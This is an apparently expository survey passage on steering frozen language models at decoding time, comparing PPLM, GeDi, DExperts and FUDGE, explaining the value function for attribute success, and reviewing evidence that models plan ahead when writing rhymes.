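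A word may also lead to different continuations in the training documents than in the frozen model's text. In film reviews, "unpredictable" often leads to praise, but in an article about a car's brakes it leads to a complaint. A guide trained only on film reviews would promote the word in both contexts. Contrasting two film-review models cancels the extra probability they both give to words about films, but it doesn't correct this mistake, because the two models give "unpredictable" different probabilities.

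A guide's forecast also extends only to the end of the kind of document it was trained on. The positive reviews that Liu and colleagues used average about 23 tokens, so an expert trained on them learns how a sentence or two will turn out, which is little help in predicting the last paragraph of an essay. The tests on topic, tone and toxicity don't measure how much foresight remains despite these problems.

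### What the methods need, and where they stand

| Method | Access to the frozen model | Guide | Must the guide share its vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Activations and gradients | Word list or small classifier | No separate text model, since the classifier reads the model's activations |
| Weighted decoding | Next-token probabilities | Word list | The listed words must match its tokens |
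| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | One class-conditional model, read twice | Yes |
| DExperts | Next-token probabilities | Expert and anti-expert | Yes |

The guide and the frozen model must share a vocabulary so that the guide's score for a token applies to the same piece of text as the model's probability. If the model writes "superb" as one token and the guide splits it in two, the guide has no single score to combine with the model's probability for that word. A guide with the same vocabulary can be much smaller than the model, and partial access to the model's probabilities may be enough. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through an interface that reported only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and reduced its toxicity to about the level they had reached with GPT-2.

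DExperts needs far more training than a word list, but a small amount can be enough. With about 650 toxic comments and roughly three minutes of fine-tuning on one processor, Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. They conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than using them to compute class probabilities. Their comparison doesn't isolate that choice, because GeDi also uses its own exponent, filter and length normalisation. Different training data probably don't explain GeDi's weaker results on tone, since retraining it on the reviews used for DExperts made it slightly worse.

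In their survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang and colleagues place DExperts at the start of a large family called contrastive decoding. Many later methods in the family need no fine-tuned expert. They contrast one model's predictions with and without a supporting document, under two opposing prompts, or at different layers. The survey puts PPLM and Yang and Klein's method in a separate family, guided decoding. This division is based on how the methods build their scores. It doesn't separate forecasts from immediate judgements, since an ideal expert's ratio is also a forecast.

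The survey lists the choice of contrast as an open problem. Some methods assume that a large model writes better than a small one and subtract the small model's predictions from the large one's, which sometimes makes the text worse. For methods that compare layers, the best layers to compare vary between datasets. Good results often require a lot of tuning.

Recent work also tries to adjust the guide's influence from token to token. *DLLG* (2026) trains a small model to decide, at each step, how much weight to give the logits of several specialised models. These models must still share a vocabulary. *CoGate* (2026), which steers models towards secure program code, argues that a ratio does not reflect the expert's confidence. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 produce the same ratio as 0.00004 and 0.00001, but the second pair may be mostly noise when it comes from trained models. If the models were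 perfect, the ratio would be enough, because it alone determines how the odds change.

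## Why a one-step objective misses attributes that come later

The exact rule for steering a frozen model also picks one token at a time, but it scores each candidate by how likely the finished text is to have the desired attribute.

### The exact rule for the next token

Write s for the prefix and s + x for the prefix with token x added. Let V(s) be the value function when the frozen model continues from s, which is the probability that the finished text has attribute a:

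V(s) = Σ_y p(y | s) × p(a | s, y)

The sum covers every complete continuation y. By the definition of conditional probability, the next-token distribution among texts with the attribute is

p(x | s, a) = p(x, a | s) / p(a | s) = p(x | s) × V(s + x) / V(s)

Tokens that raise the chance of success become more likely, and tokens that lower it become less likely. The divisor V(s) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The new probabilities add up to one because V(s) is the average of V(s + x), weighted by the model's next-token probabilities.

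Applying this rule at every token produces exactly the target distribution. In the product over a whole text, each V in a numerator cancels the same V in the next denominator. This leaves p(x) × p(a|x) / V(start), where V(start) is the divisor Z from Bayes' rule.

The soup example from the background section confirms this. Z is 0.24, and the model continues "The soup" with "arrived" 60 percent of the time and "was" 40 percent. V is 0.20 after "arrived" and 0.30 after "was". The rule gives 0.60 × 0.20 / 0.24 for "arrived" and 0.40 × 0.30 / 0.24 for "was", which both equal 0.50. This matches the target distribution, which gives half its probability to the sentence with "arrived" and half to the two with "was". *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for yes-or-no attributes, no other token-by-token rule gives the target distribution.

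*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls V the expected attribute probability. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which studies text that must obey a formal grammar, calls V future validity.

Computing V exactly is rarely practical, for the same reason as computing Z. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact calculation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast solution. The calculation is #P-hard even for a toy language model that draws every token independently.

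### A token that scores well and ends badly

A one-step method avoids this calculation. Where the exact rule has V(s + x), it uses c(s + x), the classifier's score for the unfinished text:

q(x | s) ∝ p(x | s) × c(s + x)

PPLM doesn't multiply probabilities like this, but its greedy objective has the same horizon.

Suppose a model is writing a film review that should be positive overall, and it has reached "Unlike the rest of the film, the opening was". The next word will be either "superb" or "dull", each with probability 0.5. The classifier gives the prefix a score of 0.8 after "superb" and 0.2 after "dull", because "superb" is praise. But praising the opening here implies criticism of the rest of the film, so the finished review is positive with probability 0.1 after "superb" and 0.6 after "dull".

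Assume first that the method steers only this token and the model then continues without steering. With no steering at all, the chance of a positive review is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. One-step steering chooses A with probability 0.8, so the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Doubling the classifier's weight squares its scores, which raises the probability of A to 0.94 and lowers the chance of a positive review to 0.13. If the method uses V instead, B becomes six times as likely as A, and the chance of a positive review rises to 0.53.

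| Weight on the score | Success using the classifier's score | Success using V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ½ | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

As the weight grows, the middle column approaches 0.10, the result of always choosing A, and the last column approaches 0.60, the result of always choosing B. Tuning the strength can't help the one-step method here, because its best setting is zero.

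At a weight of 1, a short formula gives the effect of one-step steering on success:

change in success = Cov(c, V) / (average of c)

The covariance and the average both weight each candidate by the model's own next-token probability. Here the covariance is −0.075 and the average score is 0.5, so the probability of success changes by −0.075/0.5 = −0.15. One-step steering helps at a given token if candidates with high classifier scores tend to have high V. If the scores and V are uncorrelated, steering changes the text without making success more likely.

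The weight of 1 in the last column samples from p(x|a). Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, have the slightly different aim of raising the expected reward while penalising divergence at each token. The best rule for that aim multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength, so like the exact rule it favours tokens with higher V. In the example, it raises B's probability relative to A's by a factor of exp(0.5λ), which matches the exact rule's factor of six when λ is about 3.6.

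### Attributes that a fragment doesn't reveal

Rhyme is a simple case because it depends on the last word of a line. Suppose a line must rhyme with "moon", and the model has written "The ships will leave the harbour". It could continue with "very" or "at". Neither word rhymes, so a classifier that checks only the latest word scores them equally. But "very" often leads to "soon", while "at" leads to "dawn" or "night" more often than to "noon". The classifier can't steer towards a rhyme until the last word, and by then a rhyming word may not fit the sentence unless the earlier words happen to lead to one. It would also favour "soon" right after "The ships will", which uses up the obvious rhyme too early in the line.

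Topic words also need preparation, though less strictly. Suppose a passage should use words from an astronomy list, such as "planet" and "orbit", and the model has written "Last night she went outside with her". Continuing with "telescope" makes a listed word likely within the next sentence, while "umbrella" doesn't, but a score that counts only listed words treats them alike because neither is on the list. PPLM may still make "telescope" more likely as a side effect of favouring "planet", but it doesn't estimate whether "telescope" will lead to a listed word. Yang and Klein give an example from their own method, which makes predictions about the finished text. It wrote about a "mysterious ship" before mentioning "Earth", although only "Earth" was on its list of space words.

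Reversals can make the one-step score misleading, not just uninformative. "The hotel seemed grim at first, but" usually introduces praise, and "The hotel seemed perfect at first, but" usually introduces a complaint. A classifier that reads only as far as "grim" or "perfect" scores the second opening as more positive. If the user just wants a positive review, the model can avoid such constructions, and the main loss is variety. The problem is worse if the user wants the reversal, as in a story about recovering from a disaster. The disaster has to come first, and steering every sentence towards a happy tone makes the model less likely to write it.

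Some choices can't be undone. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, give an example in which a model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Such rules are commonly enforced by masking, which sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero. Masking allowed the token "mortg" because it has only five letters. The natural way to continue is to complete "mortgage", but that breaks the rule, so the sentence was stuck. V after "mortg" would therefore be close to zero, even though the mask allows the token. In another sample, the model got around the rule by writing "infl- ation".

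Masking can distort the output even when it never gets stuck. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates this with strings of three binary digits that must contain exactly one 1. The unsteered model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for each digit, so the valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. Masking allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit and leaves them equally likely. Every string that starts with 1 must then become 100, so 100 appears half the time and the other two appear a quarter of the time each. Weighting each first digit by V, the probability that it leads to a valid string, corrects this. V is 1/2 for 0 and 1/4 for 1, so 0 should be twice as likely as 1.

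In real models this distortion can be very large. Nie and colleagues measured it as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote balanced brackets up to 16 symbols long and at most three levels deep, the distance between its masked output and the exact target was 0.996. Without masking, the model produced valid brackets only about once in ten million attempts, so the target depended heavily on which early tokens made success possible. For small sets of 3 to 24 valid texts in JSON, a common data format, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

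### When one step is enough

One-step reweighting is exact at a given token if the classifier's scores are proportional to V across the candidates, since rescaling the probabilities cancels any constant factor. Nie and colleagues prove that masking, which gives every permitted token the same score, is exact only if V is also the same for all of them. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) states a similar condition for graded scores.

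The condition always holds at the last token, because the text is then complete and V equals the classifier's score. A one-step method has less to miss when less text remains to be generated.

It can also hold earlier if the attribute depends on each token separately. Weng and colleagues use classifiers of this kind, which multiply together one weight for each token:

p(a|x) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

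V is then the product of the weights so far multiplied by the expected product of the weights still to come. One-step scoring includes only the first part, and it is exact if the second part is the same for every candidate token. A rule to use British spelling nearly meets this condition, because "color" breaks the rule immediately and choosing between two harmless words rarely has much effect on later spelling. The limit of five letters per word doesn't meet it if the model builds words from several tokens, because "mortg" is within the limit but the next token will probably make the word too long.

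Few attributes depend on each token independently of the others. Weng and colleagues found that a classifier that treats each word separately matched toxicity scores less closely than neural classifiers did, so whether a passage is toxic depends partly on how its words combine.

A weaker condition is enough for one-step steering to help. If the classifier ranks the candidates in the same order as V does, steering by its scores can't reduce the chance of success, whatever the steering strength. The resulting distribution may still be wrong. For example, if the scores are too similar, steering will be weaker than it should be, but a user can correct much of that by adjusting the strength. Tone in a short, straightforward review probably meets the ranking condition most of the time, since "delicious" is both positive in itself and a sign of more praise to come.

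There is some evidence that scores for partial texts often correlate with final scores. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested a reward model, which gives a text a numerical score for quality, on responses to 50 prompts. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there are no ties, the partial scores put two responses in the same order as the final scores about 71 percent of the time after one block and 92 percent after three. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.78 after 32 tokens and more than 0.90 after 64.

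These results support using partial scores to discard weak drafts, but they are weaker evidence for using them to choose single tokens. The correlations come from comparing stretches of text that can differ in dozens of words, while steering compares prefixes that differ only in their last token and often have only small differences in V. Some of the rise in correlation is also unsurprising, because a longer prefix contains more of the text that the final score covers.

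### Other faults that produce similar failures

A one-step method can fail for reasons that looking further ahead wouldn't fix. The most basic is a classifier that scores finished texts incorrectly. V is an average of the classifier's scores on complete texts, so computing V perfectly would steer the model more effectively toward the wrong target. For example, a word list that counts "space" in a restaurant review as astronomy would make the same mistake at any horizon. Comparing the classifier's scores for finished passages with human judgements can reveal this fault.

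A related problem is that some classifiers work well on complete texts but poorly on fragments. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training a reward model to tell which of two complete texts people prefer places no constraint on its scores for unfinished texts. For example, a reward model can fit the training data perfectly and still give every fragment a score of zero, so that steering with it has no effect until the last token. Real networks usually give fragments more sensible scores, but nothing in their training guarantees it. Even a classifier that judged every fragment correctly would not solve the horizon problem. In the film review, the classifier correctly labels "the opening was superb" as praise, but that label doesn't predict the rest of the review.

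When Yang and Klein tested PPLM on rhymed couplets, it never succeeded. However, they found that its predictors of rhyme and metre were very poor, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of looking only one token ahead.

Too much steering strength is another fault, which makes text repetitive or garbled. A mismatch between c and V can instead leave the text fluent but lower its success rate below the unsteered model's, as in the middle column of the film-review table. Increasing the strength gradually from zero can help distinguish the two problems. If success falls from the start while the text stays fluent, the score is probably ranking tokens in the wrong order, because of a short horizon or a poor classifier.

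Using gradients on discrete text adds further error. PPLM relies on an averaged stand-in token, so its gradient may not even favor the next token that the classifier would score highest. Token reweighting avoids this problem by scoring actual tokens, but it still looks only one step ahead if its scores cover only the text so far.

Grammar rules let us study the short horizon almost in isolation, because a program can check with certainty whether a prefix still permits a valid text, and masking involves no gradients or strength setting. In another test with the same bracket rules, in which masking did less badly, Nie and colleagues varied how far ahead the method looked. The distance from the target was 0.418 with plain masking, 0.359 when the score included one more token, and 0.014 with an exact calculation of V. Looking one token further removed only 14 percent of the error. However, their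 one-token version reused the current next-token probabilities instead of computing new ones for each candidate, and a version that computed them might do better. For some JSON formats, this shortcut made the distortion worse.

This comes close to a controlled test of how looking further ahead affects the result, which the PPLM experiments lack. But it concerns strict formal rules, and the error is probably smaller for an attribute such as tone, where most prefixes can still lead to many good endings.

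### Steering again at every token

The film-review example steered only one token, but PPLM and most reweighting methods steer every token. A poor early choice might therefore do little harm, since the method can push the text back towards the attribute later.

Suppose later steering multiplies the odds of a positive review by nine, whichever token came first. The chance of success then rises from 0.1 to 0.50 after A and from 0.6 to 0.93 after B. If one-step steering also guides the choice of the first token, the overall chance is 0.59, compared with 0.35 without any steering. It would be 0.72 if the model chose the first token without steering, and 0.87 if V guided that choice. A good average result therefore doesn't show that the one-step score was right at each token, because a method can improve results overall even when some of its choices make them worse.

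Correction also takes the text further from what the model would normally write. Lipkin and colleagues use a result on yes-or-no conditions which implies that forcing a positive ending requires a KL divergence of −log V. This is 2.3 after "superb" and 0.5 after "dull". The model would need ten attempts on average to finish the "superb" review positively, and fewer than two to finish the "dull" one positively. Strong steering might produce a positive review from the "superb" opening, but the result is more likely to sound forced or contradict itself.

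Steering again at later tokens works best if later text can outweigh earlier text. A passage that starts off topic can still become a passage about science, and one lukewarm sentence does little harm to a long, enthusiastic review. It works badly if a single error decides the outcome, because later words can't repair a line that has ended without its rhyme or remove an insult from a passage that had to contain none. The classifier must also detect the problem while there is still time to act, and in the rhyme example it detects nothing until the last word.

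Direct measurements of V show both recovery and lasting damage. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven language models solve maths problems and estimated V after each token as the share of 64 rollouts (trial continuations) that reached the correct answer. They call a token that causes a sharp, statistically significant drop in V a "cliff token". In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was factorising 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, after which most continuations led to a wrong answer. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes similar "pivotal tokens", which can also raise the chance of success.

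The researchers then restarted failed solutions just before or just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of problems, new continuations succeeded 60 percent of the time when they started before the token and 23 percent when they started after it. Of 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4 percent still reached the right answer. In one of these, V fell as low as 0.16 before the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic, which brought V back to 0.80.

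None of these models was being steered, and a maths solution is unusually easy to repair because the model can write that it made a mistake and redo the calculation. This is harder to do in a poem or a product review. The study also shows that cliff tokens are hard to identify from their immediate effect. In the solution that recovered, neither of the two cliff tokens was the arithmetic error.

Expecting later correction also changes which token is best now, because V assumes that the frozen model will write the rest without steering. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give an example with three possible texts. One prefix is equally likely to lead to a text with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6, so its average reward is 0. Another prefix always leads to a reward of 4. V prefers the second prefix, although the best text starts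 with the first. The paper concludes that a prefix's score should be the reward of the best text it can lead to. This suits a method that searches for the single best text and can reliably find it. For sampling from p(x|a), the average is correct. The average is also safer if a one-step method will choose the later tokens, because that method may be unable to steer away from the text with a reward of −6.

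Errors can also accumulate as steering is repeated. Meng and colleagues calculate how far the output can drift from the target if a method's score is always within a given factor of V. For a text of 50 tokens and scores within about 10 percent of V, the KL divergence from the target stays below 9.7. If the scores also average correctly from one token to the next, as V does, the limit is 0.19 and doesn't grow with length. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors may be much smaller. But there is no reason to expect a classifier that scores fragments as they stand to meet the averaging condition. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also studies how errors in a guide can grow during generation. Its method erases some of the text already written and tries again, which steering the next token can't do.

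## Whether a frozen model plans ahead by itself

A frozen model may already take later text into account when it predicts the next token. If so, its own probabilities would bring some foresight into the steered text, even if the classifier guides only one token at a time. The model can prepare for what the prompt calls for, such as a rhyme, but it has no information about a target that exists only in the attached classifier.

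Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans. Some internal representation must cause the model to produce a specific later word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to that word, such as "an" before "accountant" (backward planning). Predicting the later word from the activations isn't enough to show planning, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict far ahead but doesn't need to plan.

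### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, writes rhyming couplets. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word.

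After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit". Steering these features had an effect only at the line break.

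The researchers also switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. This shows that the model can write towards a word chosen for it, but it doesn't show how often the model plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their imitation network missed some of the features.

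### Open models and the effect of size

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat that experiment. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built a fixed vector from two sets of lines with different rhymes, much as CAA does, and added it at one token near the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then used the new rhyme about as often as it had used the correct rhyme without steering.

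Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards rhymes with "light". To measure how well the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In all 23 models, the word filled in for unsteered lines fit the original rhyme more often than chance. For steered lines, it fit the new rhyme at about the same rate, so the earlier words had changed to suit the new rhyme.

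Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which indicates forward planning. But the steered wording led to the new rhyme no more often than the original wording did, so they found little backward planning. The larger models usually began the second line with little preparation and referred back to the first line's rhyme near the end.

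Both groups studied Qwen-3, so their disagreement is probably due partly to differences between their tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place while the model chose its last word, so the model could get the rhyme from them however the second line was worded. The test by Maar and colleagues removes both and should detect weaker preparation. However, a line can pass this test because of its last few words alone, as when "sun and" leads to "rain".

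Planning one word ahead is easier to establish. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the noun that follows. The two smallest models always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Suppressing its features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Multiplying the same kind of feature by five in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many of their mistakes, so they have a weaker version of the mechanism.

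Size isn't the only factor. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear classifiers to predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break, and these worked well on the largest models of three families. They then tested whether the models used this information. While the model wrote a couplet, they replaced its activations at one position with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the output switched to that rhyme:

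| Model | Replaced at the first line's last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, got its rhyme from the last word of the first line. Llama may still prepare for the rhyme as it writes the second line, because a model can do that while using the earlier word directly. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap at the line break is too wide for the exact percentages to matter.

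### Forecasts of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about entire responses. They recorded activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small classifiers to predict features of the response. These included its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, which animal would appear in a story, and which answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The classifiers did clearly better than chance on every task, and within each model family they did better on larger models. They tracked two features during generation, and accuracy for both fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end.

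Some of these forecasts may reflect the prompt more than any plan. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a classifier could predict the length from the model's representation of the request. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether this information affects what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. Their classifiers matched the original accuracy on Llama-3 8B, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 for a choice among four animals. They then took two prompts that led to different animals and copied all the activations at the last token of one onto the other. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10 percent of the time. The words before the animal, as in "a small, curious fox", were also too general to point to a particular animal. However, the copying didn't change the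 activations at earlier tokens of the prompt, so the choice could still be stored there, as the rhyme was in most of the models in Ma and Rui's test.

### Preparation or by-product

Activations can also contain information about later text by accident. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) separated two explanations for this information in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the next token. In "breadcrumbs", the computation that helps predict the next token happens to help with later ones too.

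Ordinary training can produce pre-caching even though each prediction covers only one token. Later tokens draw on the stored activations of earlier ones, so training on an error in a later prediction also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues trained models with this signal blocked, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse those models performed.

On an artificial task designed to reward preparation, myopic training failed almost completely. On ordinary text it made little difference. A GPT-2-sized model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training (perplexities of about 27 and 30). A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 percent of the reduction in loss that comes from seeing earlier text. The training texts were only 64 tokens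 long, which left little room for long-range preparation to help. The gap in loss between ordinary and myopic training was also wider in larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Later work on Gemma 2 also supports the breadcrumbs explanation for ordinary text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that pre-cached features contributed less to forecasts of up to five tokens ahead than features that serve the immediate prediction. In Ma and Rui's tests on general text, forecasts eight tokens ahead were no better than guessing from word frequencies, but rhyme words, which came eight tokens after the line break on average, were far easier to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found a difference between tasks in small experimental models. Activations before the first output token mostly carried information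 about the next few tokens when the text came from a formal grammar, but about much later tokens when the task was to find a path through a graph.

### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

By the chain rule, a model with the right next-token probabilities needs no further ability to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that training can fail to produce those probabilities. They distinguish this problem from the accumulation of errors during generation. If a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of tokens, a 200-token answer contains at least one mistake 87 percent of the time. A program that checks the text and backtracks could still recover a good answer from such mistakes, but not if the model never learned which step to take.

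Their example is a graph in which several paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches a given goal. The model sees all the connections and must write out the correct path from the centre. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to trace the path back from the goal to find it. After that, each point has only one connection leading outwards.

In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct earlier steps. It can then predict each step after the first by following one connection, so it learns that shortcut instead of how to trace the whole path. Only the first step still requires looking ahead, and the model gets too little guidance to learn it. When the model has to write the path itself, it has to guess the first step, so with five paths it would succeed about a fifth of the time. Both a transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network,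 failed this way. Training them to predict several future tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

The puzzle shows that next-token training can fail to teach planning, but not that it usually does. Ordinary text contains many more hints about what is coming, and the rhyme experiments found planning in models that began with next-token training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may still weaken the incentive to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" during training is given the correct "an" anyway and never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning might encourage more planning because the model continues from its own words. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

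Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, survey this debate and suggest that models represent longer stretches of text internally but have to express them one token at a time. But writing one token at a time is not the limit, because it loses nothing if the probabilities are right. Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle is a case where training gets the probabilities wrong.

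### What this means for steering

If a model's activations contain a plan, a classifier that reads them could respond to words that the model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features for a planned word seem to be the ordinary features for that word, so a tone classifier trained on finished reviews might react to a planned "superb" much as it reacts to a written one. Even without a plan, PPLM's classifier has some access to later text. It reads the last layer, where the activation at each token determines the logits for the following token. When it scores the stand-in for the next token, its input therefore includes the model's prediction for the token after that. But neither PPLM's classifier nor K-Steering's was trained to forecast an ending.

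A plan is also easier to detect than to change. In Llama-3.1-70B, a classifier at the line break could identify the coming rhyme. A gradient step there could raise the classifier's score, but it probably wouldn't change the rhyme, because the model takes the rhyme from another token. Most of the tested models keep the rhyme at the end of the previous line, which PPLM's five-token window for word lists would no longer reach by the time the model was halfway through a line.

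Steering could also disrupt a plan. In a test that resembles strong token reweighting, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article themselves and let the model continue. With the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80 percent of the time. With the wrong one, the best models did so only 30 to 40 percent of the time. More worryingly, in a test of number agreement where the right answer was several dogs, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow a supplied "there is" with "1", which made the sentence grammatical but false. Smaller models kept the right number and made a grammatical error instead.

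Changing activations can do similar damage while leaving the text fluent, so a fluency score would miss it. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed features that mark the end of a line of poetry, all the models except the smallest rhymed less than 20 percent of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly, though the lines still read well. In the Claude experiment, switching on "green" after a line ending in "light" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which has the requested word but doesn't rhyme.

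None of these experiments steered the model with an attribute classifier, so both effects are only inferred for methods such as PPLM and DExperts. Maar and colleagues came closest, since a rhyme is an attribute of a finished line. Their fixed vector changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, but they built it for a known rhyme and chose the layer and token where it worked best. Researchers could test disruption directly by steering couplets towards a positive tone and counting how many still rhymed.

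## Guides trained to predict the finished text

A frozen model can't plan for a target that exists only in an attached classifier, so the guide has to predict whether the finished text will meet it. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) trains its guide on unfinished texts, each given the label of the finished text it comes from.

### How FUDGE learns to forecast

Yang and Klein turn every prefix of a labelled text into a training example and give it the label of the complete text. If a review labelled positive reads "The plot drags at first, but the ending is wonderful", the prefix "The plot drags" also gets a positive label, even though it is a complaint.

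Other reviews open with the same words but end negatively, so the fragment also appears with a negative label. If 30 of 100 reviews that begin this way are positive, the guide minimizes its training error by predicting 0.3. That number equals the value function V if the frozen model would continue the fragment as the training texts do. A classifier trained only on complete reviews would probably score the fragment as a complaint.

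During generation, FUDGE appends each of the frozen model's 200 most probable next tokens to the prefix and computes a forecast for each extended prefix. It multiplies the model's probabilities by these forecasts and rescales the results. With perfect forecasts and no cutoff, this would sample exactly from p(x|a). The cutoff saves time but excludes all lower-ranked tokens, even those that might be useful. The guides are small networks that take the text itself as input, so FUDGE needs only the frozen model's output probabilities.

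### Completing Shakespeare's couplets

In their hardest test, Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. The second line had to have ten syllables in iambic metre (alternating unstressed and stressed), rhyme with the first, and end a sentence. A rule-based program checked all three conditions.

FUDGE used a separate guide for each condition and multiplied their forecasts, which treats the conditions as independent. The guides for rhyme and sentence ending also received the number of syllables left in the line. All three learned from 10 million passages written by GPT-2, with up to ten syllables cut from the end. Almost none of these passages contained a correct couplet, but many met one of the conditions by chance, which was enough to train each guide.

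| Method | Success | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

Shakespeare's own verse fails the program's check more than half the time because the program rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations, so FUDGE's similar score is a poor measure of how good its verse is.

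One couplet shows the effect of the forecasts. The first line ended in "fear", and after seven syllables of the second, FUDGE had written "for this shall be the end. That's". The word "clear" would have rhymed, but it would have been the eighth syllable, so FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth.

PPLM's score of zero is less informative, because its guides for rhyme and metre were poor and would probably have failed however far ahead they predicted. They took GPT-2's last layer as input instead of the text.

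### Staying on topic

For topics, Yang and Klein repeated PPLM's original setup of seven word lists, 20 openings and three passages for each pair. Their guide estimates the probability that a given word will appear anywhere from the current token onwards. A passage about space doesn't need all 18 words on the space list, so they aim for about four. For a list of N words, FUDGE multiplies a candidate token's probability by

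∏ⱼ P(word j appears | prefix + token)^(4/N)

With 18 words the exponent is 0.22, so a token that doubles the chance of a single listed word gains a factor of only 1.17, while one that doubles the chance of each of the 18 gains a factor of 16. This favours tokens that lead into the topic as a whole.

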